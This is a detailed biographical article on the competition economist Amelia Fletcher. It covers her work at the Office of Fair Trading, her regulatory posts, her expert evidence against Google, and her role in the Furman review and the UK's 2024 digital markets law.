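# Amelia Fletcher: career in competition policy, from the Office of Fair Trading to digital markets and AI

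## Education, consultancy and the Office of Fair Trading, 1985 to 2013

Amelia Fletcher is a British economist who specialises in competition policy, the laws and public bodies that act against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. She took three degrees at Oxford between 1985 and 1994, worked for two economic consultancies until 2001, and was then Chief Economist of the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the UK's competition and consumer authority, until 2013. She has been Professor of Competition Policy at the University of East Anglia since April 2013. From 2016 to 2023 she was a non-executive director (a part-time board member with no management role) of the Competition and Markets Authority, which replaced the OFT. She sat on the panel behind the Furman review, the 2019 report that led to the UK's digital markets law. She became an OBE in 2014 and a CBE in 2020. Since the 1980s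 she has also sung in indie-pop bands, including Talulah Gosh, Heavenly and Tender Trap.

### Competition policy and the OFT

A shop that overcharges loses customers to the shop next door. Firms can escape that pressure by agreeing prices with their rivals, using a dominant position to shut them out, or buying them. Competition law forbids the first two and lets an authority examine the third, usually before the deal goes through. The National Audit Office's *Enforcing competition in markets* (2005) opens with the example of replica England football shirts, for which most high-street shops were charging £40 in 2001. The OFT investigated, and by August 2003 shoppers could find one for £25.

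The OFT opened on 1 November 1973 and closed on 31 March 2014, according to the foreword to its last annual report (Office of Fair Trading, 2014). It was a government department without a minister in charge, and its staff chose and decided their cases independently of politicians. Firms could appeal to a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The OFT enforced both consumer and competition law, and it could study a whole market even where nobody had broken any rule. If a merger or a market looked troubling enough, the OFT referred it to a separate body, the Competition Commission, for a longer inquiry. In one case in 2009-10, the OFT fined 103 construction firms a total of £129.2 million for colluding on building contracts (Office of Fair Trading, *Annual Report and Resource Accounts 2009-10*, 2010).

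### Oxford and the consultancies

Fletcher studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford from 1985 to 1988 and returned for an MPhil in economics from 1989 to 1991, according to the University of East Anglia. Oxford awarded her a doctorate in April 1994. Her doctoral supervisor was John Vickers, later chief economist of the Bank of England, according to Times Higher Education's *Amelia Fletcher takes UEA chair* (2013).

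Fletcher's doctorate was on self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. In *Theories of self-regulation*, Fletcher (1993) observed that the practice was spreading in the UK but that economists had given it very little theoretical attention. The central idea is that self-regulation is feasible only under particular conditions. The topic was also of practical concern to Fletcher's later employer, the OFT, which by 2010 had approved nine industry codes of conduct in markets such as estate agency, car repair and direct selling.

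Fletcher worked at London Economics from 1993 to 1999 and at Frontier Economics from 1999 to 2001. Consultancies like these prepare market analysis for companies and public bodies, and some of this analysis is used as evidence before competition authorities. She joined the OFT in 2001. The introduction to PYMNTS's *OFT's Chief Economist to join University of East Anglia* (2013) mistakenly gives the year as 2011, but the press release reprinted below it gives 2001, as does *Dr Amelia Fletcher*, a page from St Edmund Hall, her Oxford college.

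### What a chief economist does: the Lloyds TSB and HBOS case

The OFT's chief economist ran an office that handled economic policy, research and evaluation and supported the teams working on cases. The chief economist was also head of profession for all the OFT's economists, according to Mortgage Soup's *OFT appoints chief economist*, published when Fletcher's successor took over. Fletcher told Times Higher Education that the research was one of the best parts of the job, though there was never enough time for it. She said another was leading economists and keeping their training up to date.

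A competition authority does most of its economic analysis in individual cases. A case can begin with a complaint, a company's own notification of a merger, or a "super-complaint" from a designated consumer body. The team then collects evidence from the firms, their rivals and their customers, puts its concerns to the firms, hears their response and decides. Lloyds TSB's takeover of the bank HBOS in autumn 2008 went through these steps unusually quickly, and the Office of Fair Trading's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) shows where in the process economics was used.

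The Secretary of State for Business started the case on 18 September 2008, the day the banks announced the deal, by issuing a notice that gave the OFT until 24 October to report. The banks made their submission on 3 October. The OFT sent them a letter with the arguments for a full inquiry on 9 October, and they replied in person on 13 October. The OFT had to decide whether there was a "realistic prospect" that the merger would substantially lessen competition. This is a low threshold, since a prospect can be realistic even if its probability is well under 50 per cent.

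Economists first had to determine which products compete with each other. One standard test is whether customers would switch if prices rose by 5 to 10 per cent, and the OFT collected comments from customers and consumer bodies that showed this for each product.

The OFT then considered the counterfactual, the state of the market if the merger did not happen. This was hard because the banking system was close to collapse, and the banks argued that HBOS had no future as a strong competitor. The OFT's counterfactual had two stages. In the short term, HBOS would survive with government support. Later, it would either stand alone again or be sold to a buyer that raised no competition problem.

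The main finding on personal current accounts rests on the argument that a bank that grows by merger has more reason to raise its margins on existing customers and less reason to chase new ones, especially where customers rarely switch. Suppose a bank with one million accounts cuts its yearly charge by £10 to attract newcomers. If it cannot limit the cut to newcomers, it gives up £10 million a year from customers who would have stayed anyway. With two million accounts, the same cut costs £20 million and wins no more new business. HBOS had also been one of the main drivers of competition in that market. The OFT had similar worries about banking for small businesses in Scotland.

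The OFT's concern about mortgages was "more marginal", but it still objected because the deal joined the largest and third-largest lenders and because wrongly clearing a harmful merger in so large a market would be very costly. The banks promised savings that would benefit customers. The OFT found these plausible but thought they lacked enough evidence. Lloyds offered no remedies and suggested that ordinary competition law would restrain the merged bank. The OFT called this argument flawed, since rules on conduct cannot bring back a competitor that a merger has removed.

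The OFT therefore advised that the merger met the test for referral to the Competition Commission. The Bank of England, the Financial Services Authority and the Treasury had all told it that financial stability mattered more. The Office of Fair Trading's *Lloyds TSB plc / HBOS plc* (2008) records that the Secretary of State, Peter Mandelson, decided on 31 October 2008 not to refer the deal. According to The Independent's *Mandelson approves Lloyds-TSB merger*, he accepted that there were competition concerns but judged that letting the deal proceed was in the public interest. The Merger Action Group, a group of opponents, asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2008) to review the decision, but this did not stop the merger.

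It is uncertain how much of this was Fletcher's work. John Fingleton, the OFT's chief executive, signed the report, and seven staff are named below his signature, four of them with the title of economist or assistant economist. The seven include Chris Walters, who succeeded Fletcher as chief economist in 2013, but not Fletcher herself. As chief economist, she was the professional head of the economists on the team, but it is not clear that she was yet in charge of mergers.

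### Head of mergers, head of policy

Fletcher became Senior Director of Mergers in 2008 or 2009, while remaining chief economist. The year is uncertain because the lawyer Simon Pritchard held the mergers post before he became a partner at Allen & Overy in 2009, according to a later employer, Linklaters. The OFT listed Fletcher under both titles in its annual report for 2009-10. She gave up the mergers role in January 2011 and stayed on as chief economist, according to MLex's *UK Competition Authority* (2011). The OFT did not fill the vacancy and left its director of mergers, Sheldon Mills, in charge of the mergers group.

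A more ordinary case from Fletcher's time in the post concerned family history websites. Brightsolid, the owner of Find My Past, wanted to buy Friends Reunited, the owner of Genes Reunited. The two firms were among the UK's three largest suppliers of online genealogy, behind the market leader, Ancestry. Brightsolid notified the deal on 4 September 2009, and the target date for a decision was 2 November (Office of Fair Trading, 2009). The team looked at how closely the two firms competed, how much pressure smaller sites exerted, and whether new competitors were likely to enter. It did not think either the remaining competition or the threat of entry was strong enough to stop the merged firm from cutting quality or raising prices, so it referred the deal to the Competition Commission. A reference starts a longer inquiry but does not prohibit a sale, so *Competition regulator blocks Friends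 Reunited sale* (Riley, 2009) overstates the decision in its headline. The Commission later let the sale go ahead.

Fletcher was also Senior Director of Policy at some point, according to the government's biography, *Amelia Fletcher CBE*. Cavendish Elithorn had the title in the 2009-10 annual report, and Jackie Holland took over an enlarged Policy Group in July 2012, so Fletcher probably held the post between the two or before Elithorn. By 2012 the group led the OFT's policy on competition and markets, including changes to how the authority reached its decisions under the Competition Act (ChannelBiz, *OFT announces three new senior directors*, 2012).

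### Measuring whether the interventions worked

The football shirt became £15 cheaper after an investigation, but the investigation may not have caused the drop. One of the jobs of the chief economist's office was evaluation, which meant trying to work out whether the OFT's work had caused such changes. The OFT had a strong reason to do this because it had agreed with the Treasury to deliver direct benefits to consumers worth at least five times what it cost the taxpayer.

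The National Audit Office's *Progress report on maintaining competition in markets* (2009) put the direct savings from enforcing competition law at £77 million a year, on the OFT's own conservative estimate. Consultants working for the OFT thought that deterring firms from attempting cartels and other abuses was worth at least five times that amount in addition. Few other authorities in the world had tried to measure such benefits. The Office of Fair Trading's *Annual report reveals OFT delivering financial benefits of six times its cost* (2008) claimed savings of £326 million a year from all the OFT's work, including £115 million from its work on mergers. The Office of Fair Trading's *OFT publishes Annual Report 2012-13*, which covers Fletcher's last year, put the total at £422 million, more than eight times the OFT's cost.

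These totals deserve some caution because the OFT estimated them itself and had a target to meet. It did invite outsiders to check its method. In 2010 Stephen Davies, an economist at the University of East Anglia, published a review of how the OFT calculated direct benefits, and the OFT changed its methods as a result, according to the University of East Anglia's *Enhancing the effectiveness of Competition Policy by improved evaluation methodologies*. The OFT also paid for studies of particular interventions. London Economics (2009), Fletcher's first employer after Oxford, examined six past consumer cases, including the pricing of flights sold online and the conduct of a double-glazing company. For each, it identified what had been harming consumers and estimated how much of the reduction in harm was due to the OFT.

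In March 2010 the watchdog Consumer Focus complained that moving a cash ISA, a tax-free savings account, from one provider to another took too long. The OFT made recommendations, and providers agreed to complete transfers within 15 working days. An evaluation in 2013-14, after Fletcher had left, examined the recommendations' effect on switching and on the clarity of interest rates. The OFT's *Annexe H Reporting on better regulation* puts the value of faster switching to savers at between £4.07 million and £8.11 million a year. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, which suggests how uncertain such estimates are even for one narrow change.

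Merger decisions need the same exercise because they are forecasts. In March 2009 the OFT and the Competition Commission published an independent review of some of their past decisions, and Fingleton said in the announcement on WiredGov that checking forecasts against later events was a key to making better ones. The two bodies used the review in writing their first joint merger guidelines.

### The 2010 paper on behavioural economics

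Behavioural economics is the study of how people's actual decisions depart from those of a fully informed, consistent chooser. *BE in CP enforcement for financial markets*, a paper held by the University of East Anglia, points out that OFT staff had been dealing with such departures for years without using the name. In spring 2010, *What Does Behavioral Economics Mean for Competition Policy?* (Bennett, Fingleton and colleagues, 2010) addressed the subject explicitly, asking whether the new field overturned the old one. Fletcher was one of its five authors, all from the OFT, who wrote in their own names and not for the authority. The text does not identify which ideas were hers.

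They answer that behavioural economics adds to competition policy without replacing it. Economists already recognised three broad causes of market failure: market power, unequal information, and costs or benefits that fall on outsiders. Consumers' biases can count as a fourth. These biases matter for competition because firms only have a reason to offer good value if customers reward it. To do so, customers have to access information about the offers, assess it, and act on it by choosing the best deal.

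Biases can interfere at each step. People will cross town for £10 off a £20 pen but not for £10 off a £500 television, so they search too little when buying expensive goods. When faced with too much information, they rely on rules of thumb. They put off switching because they are confident they will do it later. Firms can make these problems worse by revealing the full price only at the end of a purchase, making tariffs hard to compare, or insisting that customers cancel by registered post. Earlier economics had dealt with the costs of searching and switching but had largely overlooked the middle step, assessing.

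Competition does not always cure the problem, and the paper explains why with a model of two kinds of customer. "Myopes" overlook the price of extras, while "sophisticates" anticipate them and avoid them. In an invented example, a product costs £100 to supply, an extra costs nothing to supply but sells for £40, and half the customers are myopes. Competition pushes the headline price down to £80, so myopes pay £120 in total, sophisticates pay £80, and the firm breaks even. A rival that drops the hidden charge has to ask £100 upfront. Myopes stay away because they compare only the headline prices, and sophisticates stay away because they can already get the product for £80 by avoiding the extra. No firm can therefore profit from being the first to drop the charge.

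Bennett and colleagues then asked what this means for competition cases. Their best example is the European Commission's case against Microsoft, which had made its own Media Player the default on new computers. If people tend to keep whatever comes preinstalled, a default can shut rivals out. A theorist who assumes rational customers would expect it to matter little, because other players were free and easy to download. Fletcher returns to defaults throughout her later research on online choice. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about biases among firms. They suggest tentatively that managers may be overconfident about entering new markets, which would be a reason to rely less on new entry to discipline a merged company.

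They were cautious about policy, more so than the first half of the paper might suggest. They argued that most marketing that plays on biases is harmless and that consumers soon learn, for example, that a deodorant won't make them irresistible. Newspapers, consumer groups and comparison sites also help. Giving people more information may achieve nothing if they have trouble assessing it. Taking behavioural economics seriously could therefore mean less intervention.

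Their evidence that markets correct themselves is rather thin, though. The main British example is bank overdraft charges, where the OFT lost a court case and some banks then changed their tariffs anyway. They thought the publicity may well have played a part. But the OFT, a public authority, had generated that publicity with its lawsuit, and in its annual report for the same year it attributed the improvements partly to its own work with the banks. They concede that learning works badly for large or rare purchases, and that a market in which every firm exploits biases may need a push from outside.

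The OFT continued this work in May 2011 by publishing *Consumer behavioural biases in competition*, in which Huck, Zhou and Duke (2011) survey the research. The OFT had commissioned the survey from London Economics, and Fletcher wrote the foreword.

In January 2013 Fletcher announced that she was leaving for the University of East Anglia. She told Times Higher Education that she had not been sure of getting a professorship, because she had run and commissioned a lot of economic research but published little of it under her own name.

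## Professor, regulator and expert witness since 2013

### The Centre for Competition Policy

At the University of East Anglia, Fletcher belongs to Norwich Business School and the Centre for Competition Policy, a research group in which economists, lawyers and political scientists study competition, consumer protection and regulation. A St Edmund Hall biography that seems to date from 2020 lists her as the centre's deputy director. According to the university, she has been an editor of the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* since March 2018.

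Some of her research there continued what she had done at the OFT. From January to August 2015 she worked with Peter Ormosi and three other colleagues on a retrospective study of EU mergers and merger control. To isolate a merger's effect on prices, such a study usually needs a comparison group. If prices rose by 6 per cent after a merger, and by 4 per cent in a similar market that the merger did not affect, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. The choice of comparison matters because anything else that affected only one of the two markets will look like an effect of the merger.

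Fletcher was also a co-investigator on a project about equity and justice in retail energy markets, which Catherine Waddams led from May 2016 to October 2018. Energy pricing raises the same problem as the hidden charges in the OFT economists' 2010 paper. If suppliers keep their cheapest tariffs for people who switch, households that never switch help pay for discounts they don't receive. From 2017 to 2022 Fletcher was one of 11 co-investigators in the Network for Integrated Behavioural Science, which studied how consumers make decisions.

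Fletcher received an OBE the year after she left the OFT and a CBE while she was on the CMA board. St Edmund Hall has also made her an honorary fellow.

### Posts at four regulators

Fletcher continued to work in regulation after she became a professor. The dates below come from *Amelia Fletcher*, a profile by CERRE, the Brussels think tank where she is a research fellow, except those for the CMA, which come from the government's biography, *Amelia Fletcher CBE*.

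| Body | What it does | Fletcher's post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets | Non-executive director | 2013 to 2020 |
| Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) | Regulates the systems that carry card payments and bank transfers | Non-executive director | 2014 to 2020 |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Regulates gas and electricity companies | Member of the Enforcement Decision Panel | 2014 to 2022 |
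| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Enforces competition and consumer law across the economy | Non-executive director | 1 October 2016 to 31 December 2023 |

The government's biography records her retirement from the CMA but still lists the Ofgem panel as a current post, which is probably out of date.

The other three posts were board seats, but at Ofgem Fletcher was a member of the Enforcement Decision Panel. Its members decide contested cases against energy companies, separately from the staff who investigated them.

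From October 2016 until 2020, Fletcher held all four posts at once. The FCA, the PSR and Ofgem share the power to enforce competition law in their industries with the CMA, and must agree with it on who takes each case. A director who knows several of these bodies can help them work together, but may also have to step aside if they disagree.

### How the CMA board works

The CMA took over merger control from the OFT and the Competition Commission, but Parliament kept their two decisions separate. CMA staff carry out the first, shorter review. If they refer the merger, a group of at least three people from an independent panel takes over, and the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 requires that group to act independently of the board. In April 2019, for instance, an inquiry group chaired by Stuart McIntosh blocked Sainsbury's from buying its rival Asda. Fletcher was on the board at the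 time, but it had no vote on the merger.

The board sets the CMA's strategy and approves its annual plan. It also decides whether to refer a whole market for a full investigation, which an inquiry group then conducts. In November 2022 the CMA referred mobile browsers and cloud gaming, where Apple and Google control much of what other firms can offer on phones. Apple argued that the CMA had missed a legal deadline. The Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed in March 2023, but the Court of Appeal overturned its ruling that November.

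The board on which Fletcher sat did make decisions on references like this one, but it made them collectively. The published minutes of CMA board meetings generally record what members agreed, but not who argued for it. A member can also miss a discussion or withdraw from it because of a conflict of interest, so Fletcher's seat on the board is poor evidence of her own view on any particular case.

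On 10 December 2020 Fletcher became the board's Senior Independent Director. The holder of this post acts as a sounding board for the chair, hears other directors' concerns about the chair, and usually leads the chair's appraisal, but has no extra power over cases. Fletcher also sat on the Remuneration Committee.

Board members have to declare outside jobs, shareholdings and other interests, which the CMA publishes in a register. They are also expected to declare any interest in an item on a meeting's agenda, and to take no part in that item if the conflict is serious.

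### The app developers' claim against Google

Fletcher left the CMA at the end of 2023. On 23 August 2024 Barry Rodger, a professor of competition law at the University of Strathclyde, filed a claim against Google on behalf of UK app developers, with Fletcher as his economic expert. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's case page, *Professor Barry Rodger*, the two main allegations were that Google had stopped others from competing to distribute apps on Android phones, and that its commission of up to 30 per cent on app purchases, and on purchases and subscriptions within apps, was excessive and unfair.

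A collective claim of this kind needs the tribunal's permission, called certification, to go ahead. Rodger wanted an "opt-out" claim, which includes every eligible developer who does not ask to leave. At certification, the expert has to show a workable way to estimate the whole group's losses. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO Application)* (2025) records that Rodger's witness statement and Fletcher's first expert report supported the application.

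According to Fideres, the economic consultancy that worked on the report with Fletcher, it defined the markets, assessed whether Google was dominant in them and explained how Google's conduct could have caused harm. It also gave a preliminary estimate of damages and a method for improving that estimate once Google had handed over its data.

The main unknown in such an estimate is the commission that Google would have charged if it had faced more competition. Suppose a developer sold £1 million of extras in a game and paid £300,000 in commission. Google overcharged the developer by £150,000 if the competitive rate was 15 per cent, or by £100,000 if it was 20 per cent. The developer's loss may be smaller than the overcharge, because it may have raised its prices to cover some of the commission.

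The tribunal's reasons for certification put the claim at between £374 million and £859 million before interest, according to PPC Land's *Google's £260m app developer deal faces tribunal hearing on 15 September* (2026). The group had about 2,200 members, 70 to 77 per cent of whom had estimated losses below £10,000.

Fideres's marketing page says that the economic evidence "played a key role in securing certification". The tribunal's documents only partly support this. The report was half of the supporting evidence, and the tribunal accepted that the claims were strong, but it noted that it had already reached the same conclusion about a similar case brought by consumers. Google did not oppose certification or attend the hearing, and its written comments were mainly about how Rodger was paying for the case and whom he had appointed to advise him. No one had therefore yet seriously challenged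 Fletcher's economic analysis.

The tribunal discussed her evidence in more detail in June 2026, when Google asked it to remove the 25 developers with the highest revenues from the opt-out group, so that they would have had to opt in to the claim. Google argued that they were large, sophisticated companies and that they accounted for much of the claim's value. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO Variation Application)* (2026) notes that Fletcher had also written in her first report that a small number of developers earned a large share of the revenue, and that 2 or 3 per cent of the group, depending on the competitive commission rate, had each lost more than £1 million. In a group of 2,200, that is 44 to 66 developers.

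Google also relied on a later analysis by Fletcher, but it used Google's own transaction data, which the company could have used at certification. Her evidence also showed that which claimants were largest depended on the year and on how losses were calculated. This helped to persuade the tribunal that there was no principled place to divide the group. It refused Google's request, partly for these reasons and partly because the change could have derailed a trial less than four months away. The decision did not settle whether Google was dominant or had overcharged anyone.

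By then Fletcher had written two more reports. According to an uncorrected transcript of a hearing on 4 June 2026 (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2026), Rodger's barrister said that these adopted significant parts of the work of two other experts, Mr Holt and Dr Singer, to avoid duplication. The chair, Mrs Justice Bacon, had counted more than 5,000 pages of evidence and said that the tribunal would never read them all. She wanted one much shorter report from each expert. The barrister said this was a particular problem for Fletcher, who would have to start from scratch on several issues or rely on the other two experts. The tribunal still went ahead with the plan.

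The trial would have tested her analysis properly. Under the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order* (2026) of 31 July, the economists were to give evidence together, in a format known as a "hot tub", and then be cross-examined one at a time. Three days later Rodger and Google agreed to settle. Google would pay £260 million without admitting liability, according to the tribunal's *Directions Order* (2026), with £160 million for developers and £100 million for the funder, insurers and lawyers. Rijo's *£260m Google settlement halts UK app developer trial 12 days early* (2026) reports that the tribunal approved the deal on 16 September, twelve days before the trial was due to start. Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim* describes the sum as a record. Fideres prepared the distribution method, which gives developers with estimated revenue of £7,500 or less a flat £200.

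The full £260 million is about 70 per cent of the lowest estimate of the claim before interest and 30 per cent of the highest. A settlement reflects the cost of a long trial and each side's fear of losing as well as the likely damages, so this one doesn't show whether Fletcher's figures were right. Google was arguing that some revenue credited to UK developers had really gone to parent companies abroad, which could have reduced the damages. But the same tribunal had ruled in October 2025 that Apple charged developers excessive and unfair commissions, which probably made Google less confident.

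The consumers' case, led by Liz Coll, went to trial on 6 October 2026. Mobilegamer.biz's *Google defends Play Store commissions in £1bn UK class action* (2026) reports that it covers about 20 million people and that Google is contesting it. The hearing was due to last seven weeks, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Google faces UK court over app store charges* (2026). Coll's lawyers argue that developers passed the commission on to their customers. To the extent that this is true, consumers bore the cost instead of developers, so the two groups could not both have recovered the same money in full.

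### Moving between public and private work

Fideres describes Fletcher in its online profile, *Prof. Amelia Fletcher*, as a "non-exclusive affiliate" who has provided expert reports for courts in Britain and the United States, and as a special adviser to the FCA on behavioural economics. She has therefore combined a university post, public appointments and paid work on competition cases. The Google report came less than eight months after she left the CMA board.

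This is common among competition economists, for good reasons. Courts need experts who understand how authorities analyse a market, and authorities need directors who can tell when an economic argument is weak. But a former director may know confidential information about the companies she later gives evidence on. Paid work for claimants could also influence an academic's views on how strict the law should be, even if she is sincere. All the cases in Fideres's account of its technology work were brought against large technology companies.

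Several rules each address part of this problem. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 restricts disclosure of information an authority has obtained about a business, and breaking the restriction can be a crime. An expert witness's duty to help the tribunal overrides any duty to the client. Guidance for the English civil courts also bars experts from taking fees that depend on the result, whereas Rodger's lawyers were entitled to extra payments if the claim succeeded. There is no sign that Fletcher broke any of these rules.

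The rules are less helpful to readers of her work on digital policy, who need to know about the Google case to judge whether it matters. Her CERRE profile says that she "acts as an expert witness" but names no case or client. Her Fideres profile mentions a case against Google, and the tribunal's published judgments identify her as Rodger's expert.

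## The Furman review and the UK's digital markets law

In 2018 and 2019, several years before the claim against Google, Fletcher sat on the Furman review panel. Competition law is usually enforced after a firm has done harm, and a case can last for years, so the panel proposed that an authority also set rules in advance for a few very powerful platforms. Parliament passed a law on this model in 2024, and the CMA has since applied it to Google and Apple.

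### The problem put to the panel

The Chancellor, Philip Hammond, set up the Digital Competition Expert Panel in September 2018. Its chair was Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. The other members were Fletcher, the economist Diane Coyle, the competition lawyer Philip Marsden and the computer scientist Derek McAuley. According to the government's page on the *Digital Competition Expert Panel* (2019), the panel had to consider what the rise of a few big companies meant for search, social media, e-commerce and online advertising, and how to judge the effects on consumers when a service is free.

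The Digital Competition Expert Panel's *Unlocking digital competition* (2019) argued that many digital markets are prone to "tipping", in which a firm that reaches a certain size goes on to take most of the market. One cause is the network effect, in which each new user makes a service more useful to others. In an online marketplace, for example, more buyers attract more sellers, who in turn attract more buyers. Another cause is scale, since a service that costs £100 million a year to run costs £1 per user with 100 million users but £20 per user with five million. Data adds to the advantage, because a search engine that handles more queries has more evidence of which results people find useful. The panel also listed consumers' tendency to stay with defaults, which Fletcher and her OFT colleagues had written about in 2010.

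The panel accepted that a market with one large firm can be efficient, but it worried more about harms that are hard to see. A free service may collect more personal data than it could if users had alternatives, and a firm without serious rivals has less reason to innovate. IBM and Microsoft had once looked just as secure, and new technology weakened both, but the panel thought antitrust cases against them had also helped new firms compete.

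The panel thought authorities had used competition law against digital platforms rarely and too slowly. They have to define the market, show that the firm dominates it, prove an abuse and defend the decision on appeal, by which time the market may have tipped for good. A ruling about one practice can also be hard to apply to the next dispute. The CMA could order a firm to stop a practice while a case was under way, but it had not yet used its expanded powers to do so. Merger control had made little difference either. The five largest firms had made over 400 acquisitions in ten years, and no authority had blocked any of them.

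### What the panel recommended

The Digital Competition Expert Panel recommended a new digital markets unit that would actively make room for competitors. The panel disagreed with those who saw platforms as natural monopolies that the state should regulate like electricity networks, and with those who thought there was already enough competition.

The unit would work with industry on a code of conduct for firms with "strategic market status", meaning enduring power over a bottleneck that other businesses depend on. It would also make it easier for people to move their data between services, and promote open standards like those that let customers of different email providers write to each other. Where necessary, it could make a firm open some of its data to competitors, with privacy safeguards. The panel modelled much of this on Open Banking, which had required the UK's nine largest banks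 to let customers share their account data with other companies.

The panel wanted the CMA to consider the size of a merger's possible harm as well as its likelihood. For example, a platform might want to buy a start-up that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a serious rival. If the start-up succeeded, consumers would gain £1 billion, while the merger would save them £50 million. The merger therefore costs consumers £300 million on average, six times what it saves them. Under the existing test, which the panel called "unduly cautious", the CMA could not block the merger, because the start-up would probably not have become a serious rival anyway.

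The review also recommended faster interim measures, narrower grounds of appeal in antitrust cases, a CMA study of digital advertising, monitoring of algorithms and AI, and closer cooperation between countries.

The government adopted much of this, though the new merger test did not become law. The CMA studied digital advertising in 2019 and 2020, and the 2024 Act requires firms with strategic market status to report their larger acquisitions in advance.

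All five members signed the report, which does not identify Fletcher's own contributions. But one recommendation resembles the evaluation work she had overseen at the OFT. The panel wanted the CMA to look back at cases it had chosen not to bring and see how those markets had developed.

### How the law works: the example of Google search

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA the new powers, and the digital markets regime came into force on 1 January 2025. The CMA must designate a firm before it can set rules for it. Only firms with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can qualify, according to a CMA consultation document. The CMA must also find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a particular digital activity. It has nine months to decide, according to the law firm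 Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* (2026), and a designation lasts five years.

According to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*, the CMA opened the first case on 14 January 2025 and met publishers, advertisers and specialised search companies over the next three weeks. It published a proposed decision on 24 June, together with a "roadmap" of the rules it might impose later. It designated Google on 10 October, three days before the deadline. The CMA (2025) found that more than 90 per cent of searches in the UK take place on Google.

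A firm can be designated without having broken the law, and designation alone imposes no rules of conduct. The CMA must show separately that each conduct requirement is proportionate and serves "fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency", in the words of Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. The CMA consulted on a package for Google in January 2026 and imposed three requirements that June. One gives publishers more control over how Google uses their content in AI. The *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria and be open about how it does so. The *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google provide free tools that let other companies receive a person's search data if that person agrees.

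The Act's stronger tool is the pro-competition intervention. To use it, the CMA has to investigate again and show that something about the firm's activity is harming competition. It can then order a remedy such as access to data or interoperability, which means making the firm's systems work with those of its rivals. The three requirements the CMA has imposed on Google search are not pro-competition interventions.

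If the CMA investigates a suspected breach, the firm can claim the customer benefits exemption. It has to show that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and that the conduct is necessary to achieve them. Google might say, for example, that it pushed a shopping site down the results to protect people from scams. The defence would fail if Google could have removed the scams without pushing down honest sites. A firm without a valid defence faces a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Companies affected by a breach can also enforce the requirements themselves, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*.

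A firm can challenge most decisions in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but only by judicial review. The tribunal asks whether the CMA acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. In a full merits appeal, it could also decide that the CMA had reached the wrong answer and replace the CMA's decision with its own.

The CMA took almost 17 months from opening the Google case to impose the first requirement. Google then had nine months to comply, so the process will have taken a little over two years. The European Commission's antitrust case over Google's shopping results lasted much longer, from 2010 until the final appeal in 2024, though two years may seem slow for a system designed for speed.

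### Fletcher's evidence to MPs in June 2023

On 13 June 2023, Furman, Fletcher and Marsden gave evidence together to the House of Commons committee examining the bill (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2023). Fletcher told MPs that she was on the CMA board but was there with her "academic hat on" and because of the Furman review. The CMA's chief executive had given evidence that morning.

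Fletcher called the bill pro-innovation regulation. She said the panel had spoken to many firms that were struggling to innovate because they needed data, customers, finance and interoperability, and some found that the biggest platforms made these hard to get. Asked what the bill would do for a growing online business, she said it would make "quite a lot of difference, but quite small differences". For instance, an app developer might get fairer access to app stores, and a company selling through Amazon might get better access to data on its own sales.

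She compared the bill with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which became law in 2022. The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes fixed thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company can contest this, but any gatekeeper must follow a list of obligations set out in the law. Fletcher said that the EU had made enforcement easier for itself, but arguably by adopting rules that were neither proportionate nor sufficiently tailored. The UK's approach relied more on evidence about each firm, which made it slightly harder to administer. She thought the bill had found the right balance.

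Fletcher considered interoperability, data portability and access to data "pretty intrusive" measures. The EU required the first two fairly widely, but the panel had wanted to use all three only in targeted interventions, outside the core code of conduct. The CMA has not kept strictly to that division, since its data portability rule for Google search is a conduct requirement. The rule is still narrower than a general duty on every large platform because it covers only one firm and one kind of data.

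Fletcher also expected national laws to have effects abroad. A firm can easily change its terms and conditions in one country, but it is harder to build systems whose interoperability varies by country, so the firm may make the same interoperability changes everywhere. Rules in one country could also help authorities elsewhere that have only ordinary competition law, because a firm that has already changed its business model has less to lose by changing it again.

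Fletcher strongly supported judicial review because she feared that full merits appeals would make cases as burdensome as they had become under competition law. She warned that seemingly tiny changes to the bill could make it much harder to enforce. She said she felt the same way about the customer benefits exemption, apparently meaning that MPs should not loosen it. In November 2023 the government changed both parts of the bill, allowing full merits appeals against fines and dropping the word "indispensable" from the test for the exemption. It kept judicial review for decisions on which rules to impose.

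In 2024 Fletcher returned to the DMA in *The Effective Use of Economics in the EU Digital Markets Act*, written with Jacques Crémer, Fiona Scott Morton and six others. The paper accepts that the EU deliberately limited the role of economic analysis so that it could enforce the law quickly, but argues that economics is still useful for deciding which problems to tackle first and whether a firm's changes achieve what the law intended. A gatekeeper might, for example, allow rival app stores but charge them so much that none could make a profit. The paper is consistent with Fletcher's earlier comments to MPs that the DMA was easier to enforce but less tailored, and it proposes adding some tailoring when the Commission applies the rules. Because it is a joint work, not every argument in it is necessarily hers.

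### Would the law deter innovation?

The consultancy AlixPartners raised this objection within weeks of the panel's report, in *Unlocking digital competition… but locking up innovation?* (2019). The objection is that a company will invest less in a new product if it expects to have to share the results with rivals. At the 2023 hearing, the business minister Kevin Hollinrake put to the witnesses Amazon's more specific complaint that the bill would have stopped it from opening its unstaffed shops, where customers take what they want and walk out.

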